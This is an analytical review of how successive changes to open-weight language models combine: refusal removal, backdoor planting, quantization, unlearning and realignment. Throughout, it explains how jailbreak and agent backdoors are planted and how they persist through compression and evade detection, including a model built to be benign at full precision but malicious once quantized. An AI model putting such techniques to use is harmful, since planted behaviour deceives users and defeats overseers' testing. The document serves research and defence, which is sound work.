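# How Successive Modifications to a Language Model Interact: Safety Removal, Backdoors, Merging and Defences

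## What it means for one modification to affect the next

A large language model generates text using its weights, the billions of numbers its developer sets through training. Some developers publish these weights, and anyone who downloads such an open-weight model can alter it and upload the result. A model in circulation can therefore carry several changes made independently by different people. Its safety depends partly on how those changes combine. For example, removing a model's refusals might make it easier to plant a hidden behaviour afterwards, and a safety repair that works on a model altered once might fail on a model altered twice.

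### The modifications

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text, which produces a base model. Further training on requests paired with good answers turns it into an instruct model, which follows instructions. Safety training, usually part of this second stage, teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Training that continues from existing weights is called fine-tuning. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term broadly enough to include safety training, so a repair and an attack can be the same operation with different examples.

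Updating every weight in a model takes a lot of computing power. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) takes less. It leaves a block of original weights W unchanged and learns two thin matrices, U and V, whose product corrects W, so the model computes with W + UV. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If U is sixteen columns wide and V is sixteen rows high, together they hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many. The file of these corrections is called a LoRA adapter. People share adapters separately from the model, attach and detach them, or add them permanently to the weights.

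*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines tampering as a modification of a model's weights or of its internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text. The definition does not require malice, so it also covers cases where a developer accidentally weakens a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on harmless material for an ordinary product.

Refusal removal, or abliteration, is a more direct edit. In many models, activations for requests the model refuses differ from those for other requests along a consistent direction. Suppressing that direction makes the model answer many of the requests it used to refuse. Fine-tuning on examples of compliance can have a similar effect.

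A backdoor is a behaviour that someone trains into a model so that it appears only when the input contains a particular cue, the trigger. Triggers can be code words, but Li and colleagues list others that researchers have used, including long text templates, topics and changes of language. The model behaves much as before on other inputs, so ordinary testing is likely to miss the backdoor.

The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate, the share of test inputs containing the trigger on which the attacker's intended behaviour appears. It should be compared with the clean rate, which is the same share measured without the trigger. If the success rate is 80% and the clean rate is 2%, the behaviour depends largely on the trigger. If the clean rate is instead 78%, the model shows the behaviour about as often without the trigger, so the trigger adds very little.

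Other modifications are repairs or routine engineering. Realignment is safety training applied after tampering. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision so that the model fits on cheaper hardware, and merging combines the weights of several fine-tuned models by arithmetic, without further training. Such modifications may weaken a planted behaviour. They may also trigger a dormant one, which appears only after someone modifies the released model.

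### How changes accumulate

Most of this traffic passes through Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) reconstructed family trees for the 1.86 million models on the site at the time. One tree starts from an IBM Granite model with eighteen direct descendants, thirteen of them quantized copies and five fine-tuned versions. Only two of the eighteen have descendants, yet the family has 146 derivatives over five generations. Some other families are nearly 40 generations deep. These figures omit any steps that uploaders did not record.

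Documentation also gets thinner with each generation of models. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's model card, the document that describes a model, is on average about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30% of derivatives have cards with wording that marks them as automatically generated. Someone using a fourth-generation model may find little information about how the second-generation model was modified.

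The number of derivatives depends on what one counts. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if it takes another model's weights and adds training, quantization or merging, but not if it only reuses the same code or architecture. For Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 113,000 derivatives in March, or over 200,000 when every model with a Qwen tag is included. Constellation Research quotes the site's August 2026 report, which puts the number at 151,448. The same month, Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, reported Alibaba's own figure of over 300,000. Many of these will be compressed copies that nobody retrained, but other people can still build on them. According to the August report, the third-largest source of derivatives is Unsloth, a community account that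 publishes quantized and ready-to-fine-tune builds of other organisations' models.

Safety-removing changes are passed on in the same way. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes a case in which the company Venice.ai commissioned a well-known hobbyist developer to remove the refusals from a model by the French company Mistral AI. The developer combined fine-tuning with a direct edit of the weights, and community accounts then repackaged the result 73 times. The people who remove safeguards are mostly not the ones who repackage the results, and only 24% of the producers that 10a Labs identified also redistribute.

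An attacker who wants a model without refusals can often start from a version that someone else has modified. For nine of the ten models in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), other people had already published versions with refusals removed or reduced. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) argues that long supply chains of this sort make it more likely that a single participant inserts a backdoor, and harder to determine afterwards who is accountable. This argument is based on the structure of the chain and does not include an estimate of how many models in circulation contain a backdoor.

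### Three questions inside "compounding"

People who worry that modifications compound may mean any of three things, and the same pair of modifications can compound in one sense but not in another.

Ease refers to the resources the second modification requires. For example, if an unmodified model needs 200 training examples before a backdoor works half the time, and a model whose refusals have been removed needs 120 (both numbers are invented), the first change has made the second easier. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers measure these resources in tokens of text, training steps, computing power or human effort, and that reducing one may not reduce another. Even a large relative reduction may not matter in practice, because by their estimate an attack that takes thousands of fine-tuning steps may still require only minutes and tens of dollars.

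Persistence is how much of a planted behaviour survives later training, merging or compression. Li and colleagues list it among attackers' goals. A fair comparison uses the same later treatment and measures the surviving share as well as the final level. Suppose the same retraining reduces one backdoor's strength from 75% to 45% and another's from 60% to 36%. The first ends higher, but both keep three fifths of their original strength. Some studies count surviving backdoors instead. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), a round of defensive fine-tuning erased about 56% of the original backdoors, but only about 36% when the experimenters had installed up to four together. By that count, the earlier change made the later clean-up less effective.

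Detectability needs the most careful choice of baseline. A detector gives each model a score and flags those above a chosen threshold. A low enough threshold flags every backdoored model, but also every model without a backdoor. The meaningful figure is therefore the hit rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, such as the share of backdoored models flagged when the detector also flags 1% of models without a backdoor. For combined modifications, the models without a backdoor must include some with the first change alone. Otherwise a detector that only picks up missing refusals will look like a good backdoor detector. The "stealthiness" that Li and colleagues describe as an attacker's goal is a different property. It means that the model performs normally on ordinary inputs, whether or not a detector could find the backdoor by other means.

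A model without refusals might learn a backdoor from fewer examples but also lose it sooner when retrained. Evidence that a backdoor is easy to plant therefore does not show that it will persist, and an easily planted backdoor may be just as easy to detect as any other.

### The interaction formula

Call the first modification A and the second B, and let Y be the measured behaviour, usually an attack success rate. The interaction is

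[Y(A then B) − Y(A)] − [Y(B) − Y(untouched)]

The first bracket is what B adds to a model that already has A, and the second is what B adds to an unmodified model. If the two are equal, A has not changed B's effect.

In an invented example, A is refusal removal and B trains the model to insert a planted phrase in its answers. The model inserts the phrase in 0% of answers before any modification, 0% after A alone, 60% after B alone and 75% after both. The interaction is (75 − 0) − (60 − 0), or +15 percentage points.

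The experiment needs all four models. Comparing 75% with 60% gives the same result here only because refusal removal never produced the phrase by itself. If it had done so in 20% of answers, the interaction would have been (75 − 20) − (60 − 0) = −5 percentage points, while the plain comparison would still have shown a gain of 15.

Epidemiologists use the same expression for two causes of a disease. *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* calls it the interaction contrast, which is zero exactly when each factor raises the risk by the same amount with or without the other. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that an interaction can be present when one subtracts risks and absent when one divides them. Suppose a behaviour appears in 10% of answers from the untouched model, 20% after A, 30% after B and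 60% after both. B adds 20 points without A and 40 points with it, so the interaction is +20 points by subtraction. By division there is none, because B triples the rate in either case. Subtraction suits backdoors better because their starting rate is often zero, and a ratio with a zero denominator is undefined.

The result is also noisier than any single rate, because every term adds sampling error. With 100 test answers per model, the +15 in the invented case has a 95% margin of roughly 13 points on either side, and that excludes variation between training runs. An interaction of a few points from a single run is therefore weak evidence.

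All four rates must also measure the same thing. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how often published attack success rates fail this test. The paper covers only attacks through prompts, but the same arithmetic applies to attacks on weights. An attack that works on 10% of single tries works at least once in ten independent tries about 65% of the time, so a single-try rate can't be compared with a best-of-ten rate. The judge that decides what counts as success can also fail if a modification damages the model. When Hossain and colleagues made one Qwen model as harmful as they could, with no limit on the damage, its accuracy on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell from 59% to 18%. It scored as harmful even though it had lost much of the ability that would make it useful for harm. Hossain and colleagues therefore limit their main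 comparisons to attacks that reduce a model's accuracy by at most a tenth of its original value.

A side effect of one edit differs from an interaction between edits. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) reports that suppressing a backdoor's internal direction removed most of the backdoor but also raised harmful responses by 14 points. Edits that protected refusal limited the increase to just under 6 points. This is good evidence that changing one behaviour can disturb another in the same weights. Showing an interaction would also require measuring how the same edit affects refusals in a model that never had the backdoor.

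### The ceiling problem

The formula fails when the first modification already produces the behaviour that the second one aims for. Suppose the planted behaviour is compliance with harmful requests. Refusal removal alone may raise compliance to 90%, so the injection can add at most 10 points. The table compares this case with the earlier one; all the figures are invented.

| Model | Planted phrase | Harmful compliance |
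|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0% | 5% |
| Refusal removal only | 0% | 90% |
| Injection only | 60% | 60% |
| Refusal removal, then injection | 75% | 95% |
| Interaction | +15 points | −50 points |

The interaction of −50 is an effect of the scale, not evidence that refusal removal protects a model against the injection. Even if the final model had complied every time, the interaction would have been −45, so we can't use it to judge whether the injection took hold more easily.

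Hossain and colleagues found a real case of this in a Mistral model. Before any tampering, the instruct model scored 0.64 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. The base model scored 0.31, probably because it is poor at following instructions of any kind. Under the worst attack, both scored between 0.86 and 0.90. The base model looks about twice as easy to corrupt if we compare the increases, even though the final scores are nearly equal. Hossain and colleagues therefore do not attribute the instruct model's high final score purely to susceptibility to tampering.

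Tests of whether refusal removal makes a backdoor easier to inject work better when the planted behaviour is one that refusal removal does not produce, such as a fixed phrase. If the planted behaviour is harmful compliance, a model that already complies 90% of the time needs no training examples to pass a 50% threshold, so counting the examples needed does not measure how easy injection is. Subtracting the compliance rate without the trigger does not help either, because that rate is already close to the maximum. Training must also be light enough to leave room for a difference, since an earlier modification can add at most 2 points if injection alone reaches 98%.

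### Order

In epidemiology the two factors are simply both present, and the contrast is the same whichever comes first in the formula. Modifications happen in sequence. Each one starts from the weights that the last one left, and A followed by B can yield a different model from B followed by A. The reverse order needs its own expression:

[Y(B then A) − Y(B)] − [Y(A) − Y(untouched)]

If someone injects the planted phrase first and removes refusals afterwards, and the phrase then appears in 45% of answers, the interaction is (45 − 60) − (0 − 0), or −15 points. In the other order it is +15. Three of the four measurements are the same in both calculations, so the 30-point gap comes entirely from the difference between the two final models.

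The formula measures how readily the phrase can be injected when refusal removal comes first, and how well the phrase persists through refusal removal when injection comes first. Testing whether a backdoor makes refusals easier to remove would require injecting the backdoor first and measuring harmful compliance instead of the phrase.

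## Does order matter? Editing, unlearning and compressing the same model

Most people modify models for ordinary reasons, but their changes can still interfere with one another. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien et al., July 2024), an early controlled study, applied pairs of routine modifications to the same model in both orders. Later work has built on the study and revised some of its conclusions, but it remains a clean test of how modifications combine because none of the changes was malicious or designed to survive another.

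The study covers three kinds of change. Knowledge editing replaces particular facts in a model without retraining it from scratch. Machine unlearning is meant to remove a body of knowledge, such as hazardous biology or a copyrighted book, and leave the rest intact. Compression reduces the computing resources needed to run a model, either by rounding the weights (quantization) or by setting some of them to zero (pruning).

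### The experiment

Kolbeinsson and colleagues ran their main experiments on Meta's Llama-3 8B. They edited it with ordinary fine-tuning, with LoRA, and with MEMIT, which writes many facts at once into a few layers. They tried three unlearning methods. Gradient ascent trains the model away from the correct answers, and gradient difference does the same while also training it to keep predicting ordinary text well. RMU disrupts the model's activations when the input concerns the unwanted topic. For compression, they used two pruning methods, Wanda and SparseGPT, and two quantization methods, GPTQ and AWQ. They paired each method with every method of the other two kinds and varied the strength of compression, for a total of 417 combinations.

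Edit success measures how closely the model's answers match the new facts, averaged over ten batches of 50 edits. Unlearning is measured with WMDP, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and cybersecurity. Complete unlearning should lower the score to about 25%, the level expected from random guessing. MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, measures general ability.

Most compression tools require users to decompress a model before changing it, so "compression first" in this study means compressing the model, changing it and compressing it again.

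### Measuring the effect of order

Let S be the score for one of the two modifications, with 1 as a perfect score. For a single compression strength, the study's two measures are:

Order-free error = 1 − max[S(A then B), S(B then A)]

Order sensitivity = |S(A then B) − S(B then A)|

The order-free error is how far the better order falls short of a perfect score, and the order sensitivity is the gap between the two orders. The published formula for the order-free error has a minimum where the paper's description and tables use the maximum. Kolbeinsson and colleagues also plot a curve for each order across a range of compression strengths. The order-free error is then the area above whichever curve is higher, and the order sensitivity is the area between the two curves.

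Editing the model with MEMIT and then pruning a quarter of its weights with Wanda gave an edit success of 70.11%. Pruning first gave 94.59%. The order-free error is 1 − 0.9459, or about 0.05, and the order sensitivity is 0.9459 − 0.7011, or about 0.24.

Neither measure includes the untouched model, so a large gap could mean one order did harm or the other helped. The interaction formula distinguishes these cases. MEMIT alone reached 89%, while the untouched model and the pruned-only model both scored 2%. With pruning first, the interaction is (95 − 2) − (89 − 2), or +6 points. With editing first, it is (70 − 89) − (2 − 2), or −19 points. Most of the gap therefore arises because pruning after editing damaged the edits.

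However, the effect of order is smaller in other settings. Order sensitivity was 0.05 on the instruct version of the same model, 0.01 on a Yi model and 0.00 on a Mistral model. The effect also nearly disappeared on the original model when Wanda removed 35% of the weights instead of 25%, with edit success at 85% when editing came first and 86% when pruning came first. Heavier pruning should not make edits more successful, so the 70% result is probably a quirk of one setting.

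### What compression did to edits and unlearning

Other order effects were larger, and they did not all favour the same order.

| Modification | Compression | No compression | Modification first | Compression first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Edit success (higher is better)* | | | | |
| Fine-tuning | SparseGPT, 45% of weights removed | 99% | 64% | 96% |
| Fine-tuning | GPTQ, 4-bit | 99% | 79% | 44% |
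| LoRA | GPTQ, 4-bit | 100% | 58% | 21% |
| LoRA | AWQ, 4-bit | 100% | 91% | 100% |
| *WMDP accuracy (lower is better)* | | | | |
| RMU | GPTQ, 4-bit | 29% | 27% | 45% |
| RMU | AWQ, 4-bit | 29% | 29% | 27% |
| Gradient difference | SparseGPT, 25% of weights removed | 26% | 27% | 50% |

Compression usually weakened edits, and more compression weakened them further. Fine-tuning and LoRA edits still succeeded at least 99% of the time with 8-bit quantization, whether editing or quantization came first.

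Pruning did less damage to fine-tuned edits when it came first. A likely reason is that pruning tools choose which weights to remove using general text, which doesn't cover the new facts. They may therefore remove weights that an earlier edit depends on, whereas an edit made after pruning can only use the weights that remain.

GPTQ showed the opposite pattern. After the first quantization, every weight sits exactly on a permitted value. A small edit moves it too little to reach the next value, so the second quantization may round it back. In an unquantized model, some weights already lie near a rounding boundary, and a small edit can push them across. This can't be the whole explanation, because AWQ also rounds weights and its results did not favour editing first. Kolbeinsson and colleagues suggest more generally that compression may change how a model encodes knowledge, which would make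 targeted updates harder.

Unlearning was especially difficult on some compressed models. RMU lowered the untouched model's WMDP accuracy by 29 points, from 58% to 29%, but lowered the GPTQ-quantized model's accuracy by only 11 points from its starting 56%. Low WMDP accuracy after very heavy compression is weak evidence that unlearning worked. Pruning three quarters of the weights reduced WMDP accuracy to 26% without any unlearning, but it also reduced MMLU accuracy to 23%, which is no better than guessing.

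Some editing and unlearning methods combined well. With MEMIT and RMU, edit success was 96% or 97% depending on the order, and WMDP accuracy stayed at about 30%. The two methods normally change different layers, but they combined just as well when forced to change the same layers. Kolbeinsson and colleagues attribute this to precision, since each method targets a narrow set of inputs or facts.

Gradient difference, which retrains half of the model's layers, was much less compatible. It reduced the success of fine-tuned edits from 99% to 32% when applied after them. Editing after unlearning could also undo most of the unlearning. LoRA edits made after gradient difference raised WMDP accuracy from 26% to 54%, close to the original 58%, although the edits had nothing to do with weapons.

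General ability scores can miss these effects. MMLU accuracy was 59% whether MEMIT or Wanda came first, even though edit success differed by 24 points. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites an experiment in which quantization changed 5–13.6% of answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, while overall accuracy fell by less than 2%.

### Later tests of compression after unlearning

Kolbeinsson and colleagues recommended that developers generally unlearn before they compress. Within months, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that quantizing a model after unlearning can restore much of the knowledge it was meant to forget. They used unlearning to make models forget news articles or the Harry Potter novels, then quantized the models. With unlearning methods designed to keep the model useful, the models retained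 an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge before quantization and 83% after 4-bit quantization. Quantizing to 8 bits made little difference.

In one case, a model scored 99.8 out of 100 for reproducing text from the novels. Unlearning lowered the score to 13.0, and 4-bit quantization then raised it to 75.6. Quantizing the original model lowered its score to 85.3, so the interaction is (75.6 − 13.0) − (85.3 − 99.8), or about +77 points. Quantization did not raise the score of a model trained without the novels, which was 14.3 before and 13.6 afterwards. Quantization therefore exposed knowledge that unlearning had left in the weights.

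Zhang and colleagues attribute the recovery to rounding. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 200. With 4 bits, the permitted values are 25 apart, and every weight from −12.5 up to 12.5 becomes 0. If unlearning changes a weight from 3 to 5, both versions round to 0 and the change disappears. With 8 bits, the values are about 1.6 apart, so 3 and 5 round to different numbers. Unlearning methods make small changes to avoid damaging the model, so the unlearned model, once quantized, can end up close to a quantized copy of the original.

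In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) offer a complementary explanation. They found that forgetting holds only within a narrow range of weight values, so a small disturbance can reverse it. Their baseline figures are identical to those of Zhang and colleagues, so these figures are not independent evidence of the size of the effect.

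Other experiments found much smaller recoveries. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) tested six existing unlearning methods on newer Llama and Qwen models. On the Llama model, gradient ascent reduced accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 76.3% to 26.0%, and 4-bit quantization raised it only to 31.0%. Across all WMDP tests of these methods, quantization changed accuracy by between −2.7 and +13.3 points.

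These results do not fit easily with the simplest version of the rounding explanation. Sadhu and colleagues calculated that typical changes from unlearning were 47 to 828 times smaller than the narrowest gap between permitted values. If rounding erased all of these changes, nearly all the knowledge should have returned. It probably did not because some weights start close to a rounding boundary. A change one hundredth the size of the gap still pushes about one weight in a hundred across a boundary, and each of those weights then moves by a full gap.

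The choice of test also matters. In the 2024 experiments on WMDP, RMU's effect survived 4-bit quantization. When Zhang and colleagues used RMU on the Harry Potter novels, quantization raised the score for reproducing the text from 14.2 to 50.5. Their RMU model had also lost related knowledge it was supposed to keep, and quantization restored much of that too. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that multiple-choice tests can overstate unlearning, because a model may choose the wrong letter when it can no longer produce coherent answers. WMDP accuracy near 25% is therefore weak evidence that the targeted knowledge is gone.

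Newer methods hold up better under quantization. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit quantization raised the score for reproducing news articles only from 1.1 to 5.8, compared with 25 or more for the older methods that preserved usefulness. Sadhu and colleagues enlarged any change in their selected layers that was too small to survive rounding, and quantization then lowered accuracy on the biology questions further, from 43% to 39%. In *RepSelect* (2026), quantization recovered almost nothing from the paper's own method, and for every method tested, fine-tuning on material from the forgotten subject restored at least as much knowledge as quantization did. Recovery through quantization is thus a common weakness of unlearning methods, but not a universal one.

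### Compression after safety training

Safety training is also a late change to the weights, so compression might weaken it in the same way. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) describes a model that refused to write a phishing message at full precision but wrote one after 4-bit quantization. Pruning 10–20% of the weights also weakened refusals, by amounts that varied between model designs. The phishing example is a single reply, so it shows that the failure is possible but not how common it is.

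The evidence is mixed. In models that process both images and text, *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that refusals broke down sharply once pruning removed between 30% and 50% of the weights, while 4-bit quantization preserved them better. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier evidence that compression can either weaken or strengthen refusal. Developers can also restore safety during compression. *Q-realign* (2026) combines quantization with realignment after harmful fine-tuning. Its average harmfulness score was 7.64%, about 5 points lower than the strongest alternative's.

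### What carries over to attacks

Rounding affects a small change to the weights in the same way whether the change was meant to correct a fact, teach refusal or plant a backdoor. A safety test of the full-precision model therefore can't show how the 4-bit copy will behave, and neither can a good MMLU score for the copy. The order of modifications also matters when they are malicious.

The survival rates do not carry over to deliberate attacks. Kolbeinsson and colleagues used standard editing methods and did not select for edits that would survive compression. An attacker can choose a method for its persistence and test the result against public compression tools before releasing the model. Quantized copies are common, so the attacker can also predict that many users will quantize the model. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) cites Q-Misalign, an attack that produces a model benign at full precision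 but malicious once quantized. Tests of the uncompressed model may miss this dormant behaviour.

Edited facts may also be a poor guide to how long a planted behaviour lasts through further training. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) reports that, in the worst case, fine-tuning on unrelated material reduced edit success from 93% to 50%. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that edits are fragile because they often sit in a few layers or depend on a single phrasing, whereas a model learns facts in pretraining from many different texts. An attacker who trains a behaviour into the whole model with varied examples avoids both weaknesses.

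## Are models without safety training easier to plant behaviour in?

An attacker who trains a behaviour into a whole model can choose which model to start from. Versions without refusals are easy to find, so it matters whether behaviour is easier to plant in them. A direct test would train the same behaviour in the same way into an instruct model and a copy with its refusals removed. No published experiment appears to have done this.

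The closest evidence comes from models that never had safety training, and it is mixed. Base models acquired one backdoor slightly more readily than instruct models and another much less readily, but the measurements vary so much that neither result is reliable. A comparison by OpenAI, which comes closer to isolating the effect of safety training, showed no meaningful difference with one training method and a substantial one with another.

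Models without safety training could plausibly be easier or harder to plant behaviour in. Safety training might make it harder to plant a behaviour that it taught the model to avoid, such as helping with a harmful request, but there is no obvious reason it would do the same for a harmless fixed phrase. Instruct models, however, have been trained extensively to follow instructions, which might help them learn a rule such as "when this cue appears, do that".

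### A jailbreak backdoor

The main comparison of base and instruct models comes from experiments in Li and colleagues' survey of fine-tuning attacks. They used three base models: Meta's Llama 3.2 with 1 billion and 3 billion weights, and Alibaba's Qwen3 with 4 billion. Because they ran only supplementary tests on the instruct versions of the two larger models, many of the attacks have results for base models alone. They kept the training software and tests the same wherever possible and took each attack's main settings from its original paper.

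One attack plants a jailbreak backdoor. The altered model is meant to refuse harmful requests as usual but comply when the trigger, a long passage of text, comes first. Li and colleagues gave each model 50 harmful requests, with and without the trigger. They counted the attack as successful when an answer contained no refusal wording, such as "sorry" or "cannot".

| Model | With trigger | Without trigger | Difference |
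|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B base | 84% | 78% | 6 points |
| Llama 3B base | 96% | 10% | 86 points |
| Llama 3B instruct | 82% | 0% | 82 points |
| Qwen 4B base | 64% | 0% | 64 points |
| Qwen 4B instruct | 56% | 0% | 56 points |

With the trigger, the base models complied more often than their instruct versions, by 14 points for Llama 3B and 8 points for Qwen. A rate near 50% measured on 50 prompts has a standard error of about 7 points. The 95% margin is roughly 12 points for the Llama gap and 19 for the Qwen gap, so the Llama gap is barely distinguishable from chance and the Qwen gap is too small to distinguish from it. These margins don't include variation between training runs.

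The Llama 3B base model also complied with five of the 50 requests when the trigger was absent, while the instruct version complied with none. Complying without the trigger makes the backdoor easier to notice in a model that is supposed to refuse. If we subtract each model's compliance rate without the trigger from its rate with it, the gap between the two models shrinks from 14 percentage points to 4. The 1B model barely has a backdoor, because it complies almost as often without the trigger as with it.

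A more serious difficulty is that the base models may have refused almost no harmful requests before the attack, as Li and colleagues state of base models in another experiment. If so, compliance with the trigger was already close to 100% and the attack could not raise it. The training mostly changed what happens without the trigger. The Llama 3B base model went from refusing almost nothing to refusing 90% of requests. It learned to refuse unless the trigger appears, whereas the instruct model already refused most requests and learned an exception. The base model's 96% is therefore not evidence that the exception was easier to plant. This argument may apply less to Qwen, since Li and colleagues also describe its base model as having some basic ability to refuse.

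The other experiment, which weakens refusals by overfitting a model to a few harmless questions and answers, shows the same ceiling. Compliance with harmful requests rose from 26% to 94% in the Llama 3B instruct model and from 0% to 78% in the Qwen instruct model. The three base models finished between 94% and 100%, about where they had started.

The scoring may also inflate attack success rates for base models. A keyword test counts any answer without refusal wording as a successful attack, even if the model only rambles, repeats the question or continues the prompt. When Hossain and colleagues read ten answers each from a selection of models, they found that Llama base models tended to continue the user's prompt instead of answering it. Tampering made direct replies more common, but the models still sometimes continued the prompt.

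### An agent backdoor

The second attack targets models used as agents to carry out tasks on a computer. When the trigger appears in a task, the backdoored model issues a command that downloads malicious software. Before the attack, base and instruct models almost never issue this command, whether or not they refuse harmful requests. This makes the attack a fairer test of how easily a behaviour can be planted.

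Li and colleagues trained each model twice, with a higher and a lower share of poisoned examples. With the higher share, all five models issued the command every time the trigger appeared, so the success rate doesn't distinguish them. Most had not learned to issue it only when the trigger appeared. Without the trigger, the command still appeared in 100% of the Llama 3B base model's answers and 85% of the instruct version's. For Qwen, the instruct version had the higher rate, at 100% compared with 70% for the base model.

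The lower share left more room for differences:

| Model | With trigger | Without trigger | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B base | 90% | 0% | 90 points |
| Llama 3B base | 20% | 15% | 5 points |
| Llama 3B instruct | 70% | 35% | 35 points |
| Qwen 4B base | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Qwen 4B instruct | 15% | 0% | 15 points |

Here the backdoor was easier to plant in the instruct models, the opposite of the jailbreak result. Li and colleagues conclude that an instruct model's training can make planting easier or harder, depending on the model and on how heavily the attacker poisons the data.

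The Qwen gap is weak evidence. Every rate in this experiment is a multiple of 5%, which would fit a test of only 20 prompts per model. The 15% would then be three answers. If the two Qwen models were equally susceptible and produced three such answers between them, all three would come from the same model about 23% of the time. The 50-point Llama gap is too large to explain by chance, since its margin of error would be about 27 points.

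Even so, the Llama gap may have little to do with safety training. The 1B base model has had no safety training either, and it learned the backdoor better than any other model in the table, so something else must have limited the 3B base model. One possible cause is the amount of training. Li and colleagues stopped each run automatically when the model ceased to improve, so the base and instruct versions may not have trained for equally long. The training method also matters. LoRA had worked on larger models in the original work on the attack, but it did not plant the backdoor effectively in models this small, so Li and colleagues had to update all the weights.

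Another of Li and colleagues' attacks would have suited the question better, but they ran it only on base models. It trains a model to insert a fixed piece of code whenever a certain subject comes up, a behaviour that neither refusal nor its absence would produce. The code appeared in 64–72% of answers on the chosen subject and in no more than 1.5% of answers on comparable subjects. The rate on the chosen subject leaves room for an earlier modification to raise or lower it.

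### Four measurements of one backdoor

Li and colleagues tested defences against the jailbreak backdoor several times, and each time they measured its success rate before applying the defence. There are therefore four sets of figures for what should be the same attack on the same models. The table gives these success rates with no defence in place. The columns after the first are named after the kind of defence that was applied next.

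| Model | Planting experiment | Pruning | Weight projection | Embedding repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B base | 96% | 64% | 74% | 88% |
| Llama 3B instruct | 82% | 84% | 80% | 2% |
| *Base minus instruct* | *+14* | *−20* | *−6* | *+86* |
| Qwen 4B base | 64% | 70% | 62% | 52% |
| Qwen 4B instruct | 56% | 4% | 8% | 21% |
| *Base minus instruct* | *+8* | *+66* | *+54* | *+31* |

The Qwen instruct model's rate is 56% in one experiment and 4% in another. That 52-point difference is larger than any gap between a base model and its instruct version in the planting experiment or in the agent experiment with less poison, and far too large to come from the choice of 50 prompts. Separate training runs could account for it if the attack works in some runs and fails in others. The embedding-repair figures may also come from different prompts, which might explain the 2% for the Llama instruct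 model.

The Llama base model scores higher in two experiments and lower in the other two, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain. The Qwen base model scores higher in all four. This is the most consistent sign in these experiments that a model without safety training is easier to backdoor, but the advantage ranges from 8 to 66 points. The evidence also comes from a jailbreak backdoor, and the base model's behaviour already resembles a successful attack before the backdoor is planted.

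Repeating each training run several times would show how much of the variation is chance. Without repeats, a single comparison such as 96% against 82% is very weak evidence about base and instruct models in general.

### Tampering with a fixed budget of attempts

Hossain and colleagues compared base and post-trained models more systematically, although they measured something different. Post-trained models have been through the developer's later training, including instruction training. The study applied nine kinds of tampering attack to 21 models. It tried 40 configurations of each attack on each model and kept the most harmful result that stayed within a limit on lost accuracy. This makes the comparison between models fairer, because a single fixed configuration may suit some models better than others.

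StrongREJECT, a test of harmful requests, scored the tampered models' answers from 0 to 1, using a language model to judge whether each answer refused and how specific and convincing it was. Averaged over the malicious attacks, the post-trained Qwen3 4B model scored 0.76 and its base version 0.84. Under the worst single attack, the scores were closer, at 0.85 and 0.89. Post-trained Qwen3 models of other sizes also tended to score lower than their base versions, while the Llama 3 models showed the opposite pattern.

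Hossain and colleagues repeated the scoring with a second grader. Its averages for malicious attacks are:

| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The effect has the same direction in every model within each family. The second grader's makers trained it on scores from the same kind of grading as the first, so it adds less confirmation than it seems to.

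Splitting the score into its parts helps explain the difference between the families. After tampering, the post-trained Qwen3 4B model refused 15% of harmful requests and the base version refused 9%. The post-trained model's harmful answers were also slightly less specific and less convincing. At 8B, the refusal rates were almost the same, at 11% and 10%, and most of the remaining difference was in the quality of the answers.

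After tampering, the base and instruct versions of the 8B Llama model each refused 10% of the time, but the instruct version wrote slightly more specific and convincing harmful answers. Hossain and colleagues suggest that instruction training makes a model better at answering in general, and that this skill survives the tampering. This explanation fits the 8B models well but does not fully explain the difference at 1B, where the instruct model also refused less often than the base model (12% against 20%).

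These results measure how harmful a model can become, so they do not directly show how easily someone can plant a hidden behaviour. One of the nine attacks uses a backdoor technique, but Hossain and colleagues ran it with entirely harmful training data, because someone who controls the weights does not need to hide the harmful examples. Small differences between scores may also reflect luck in the search, since each score is the highest of many attempts.

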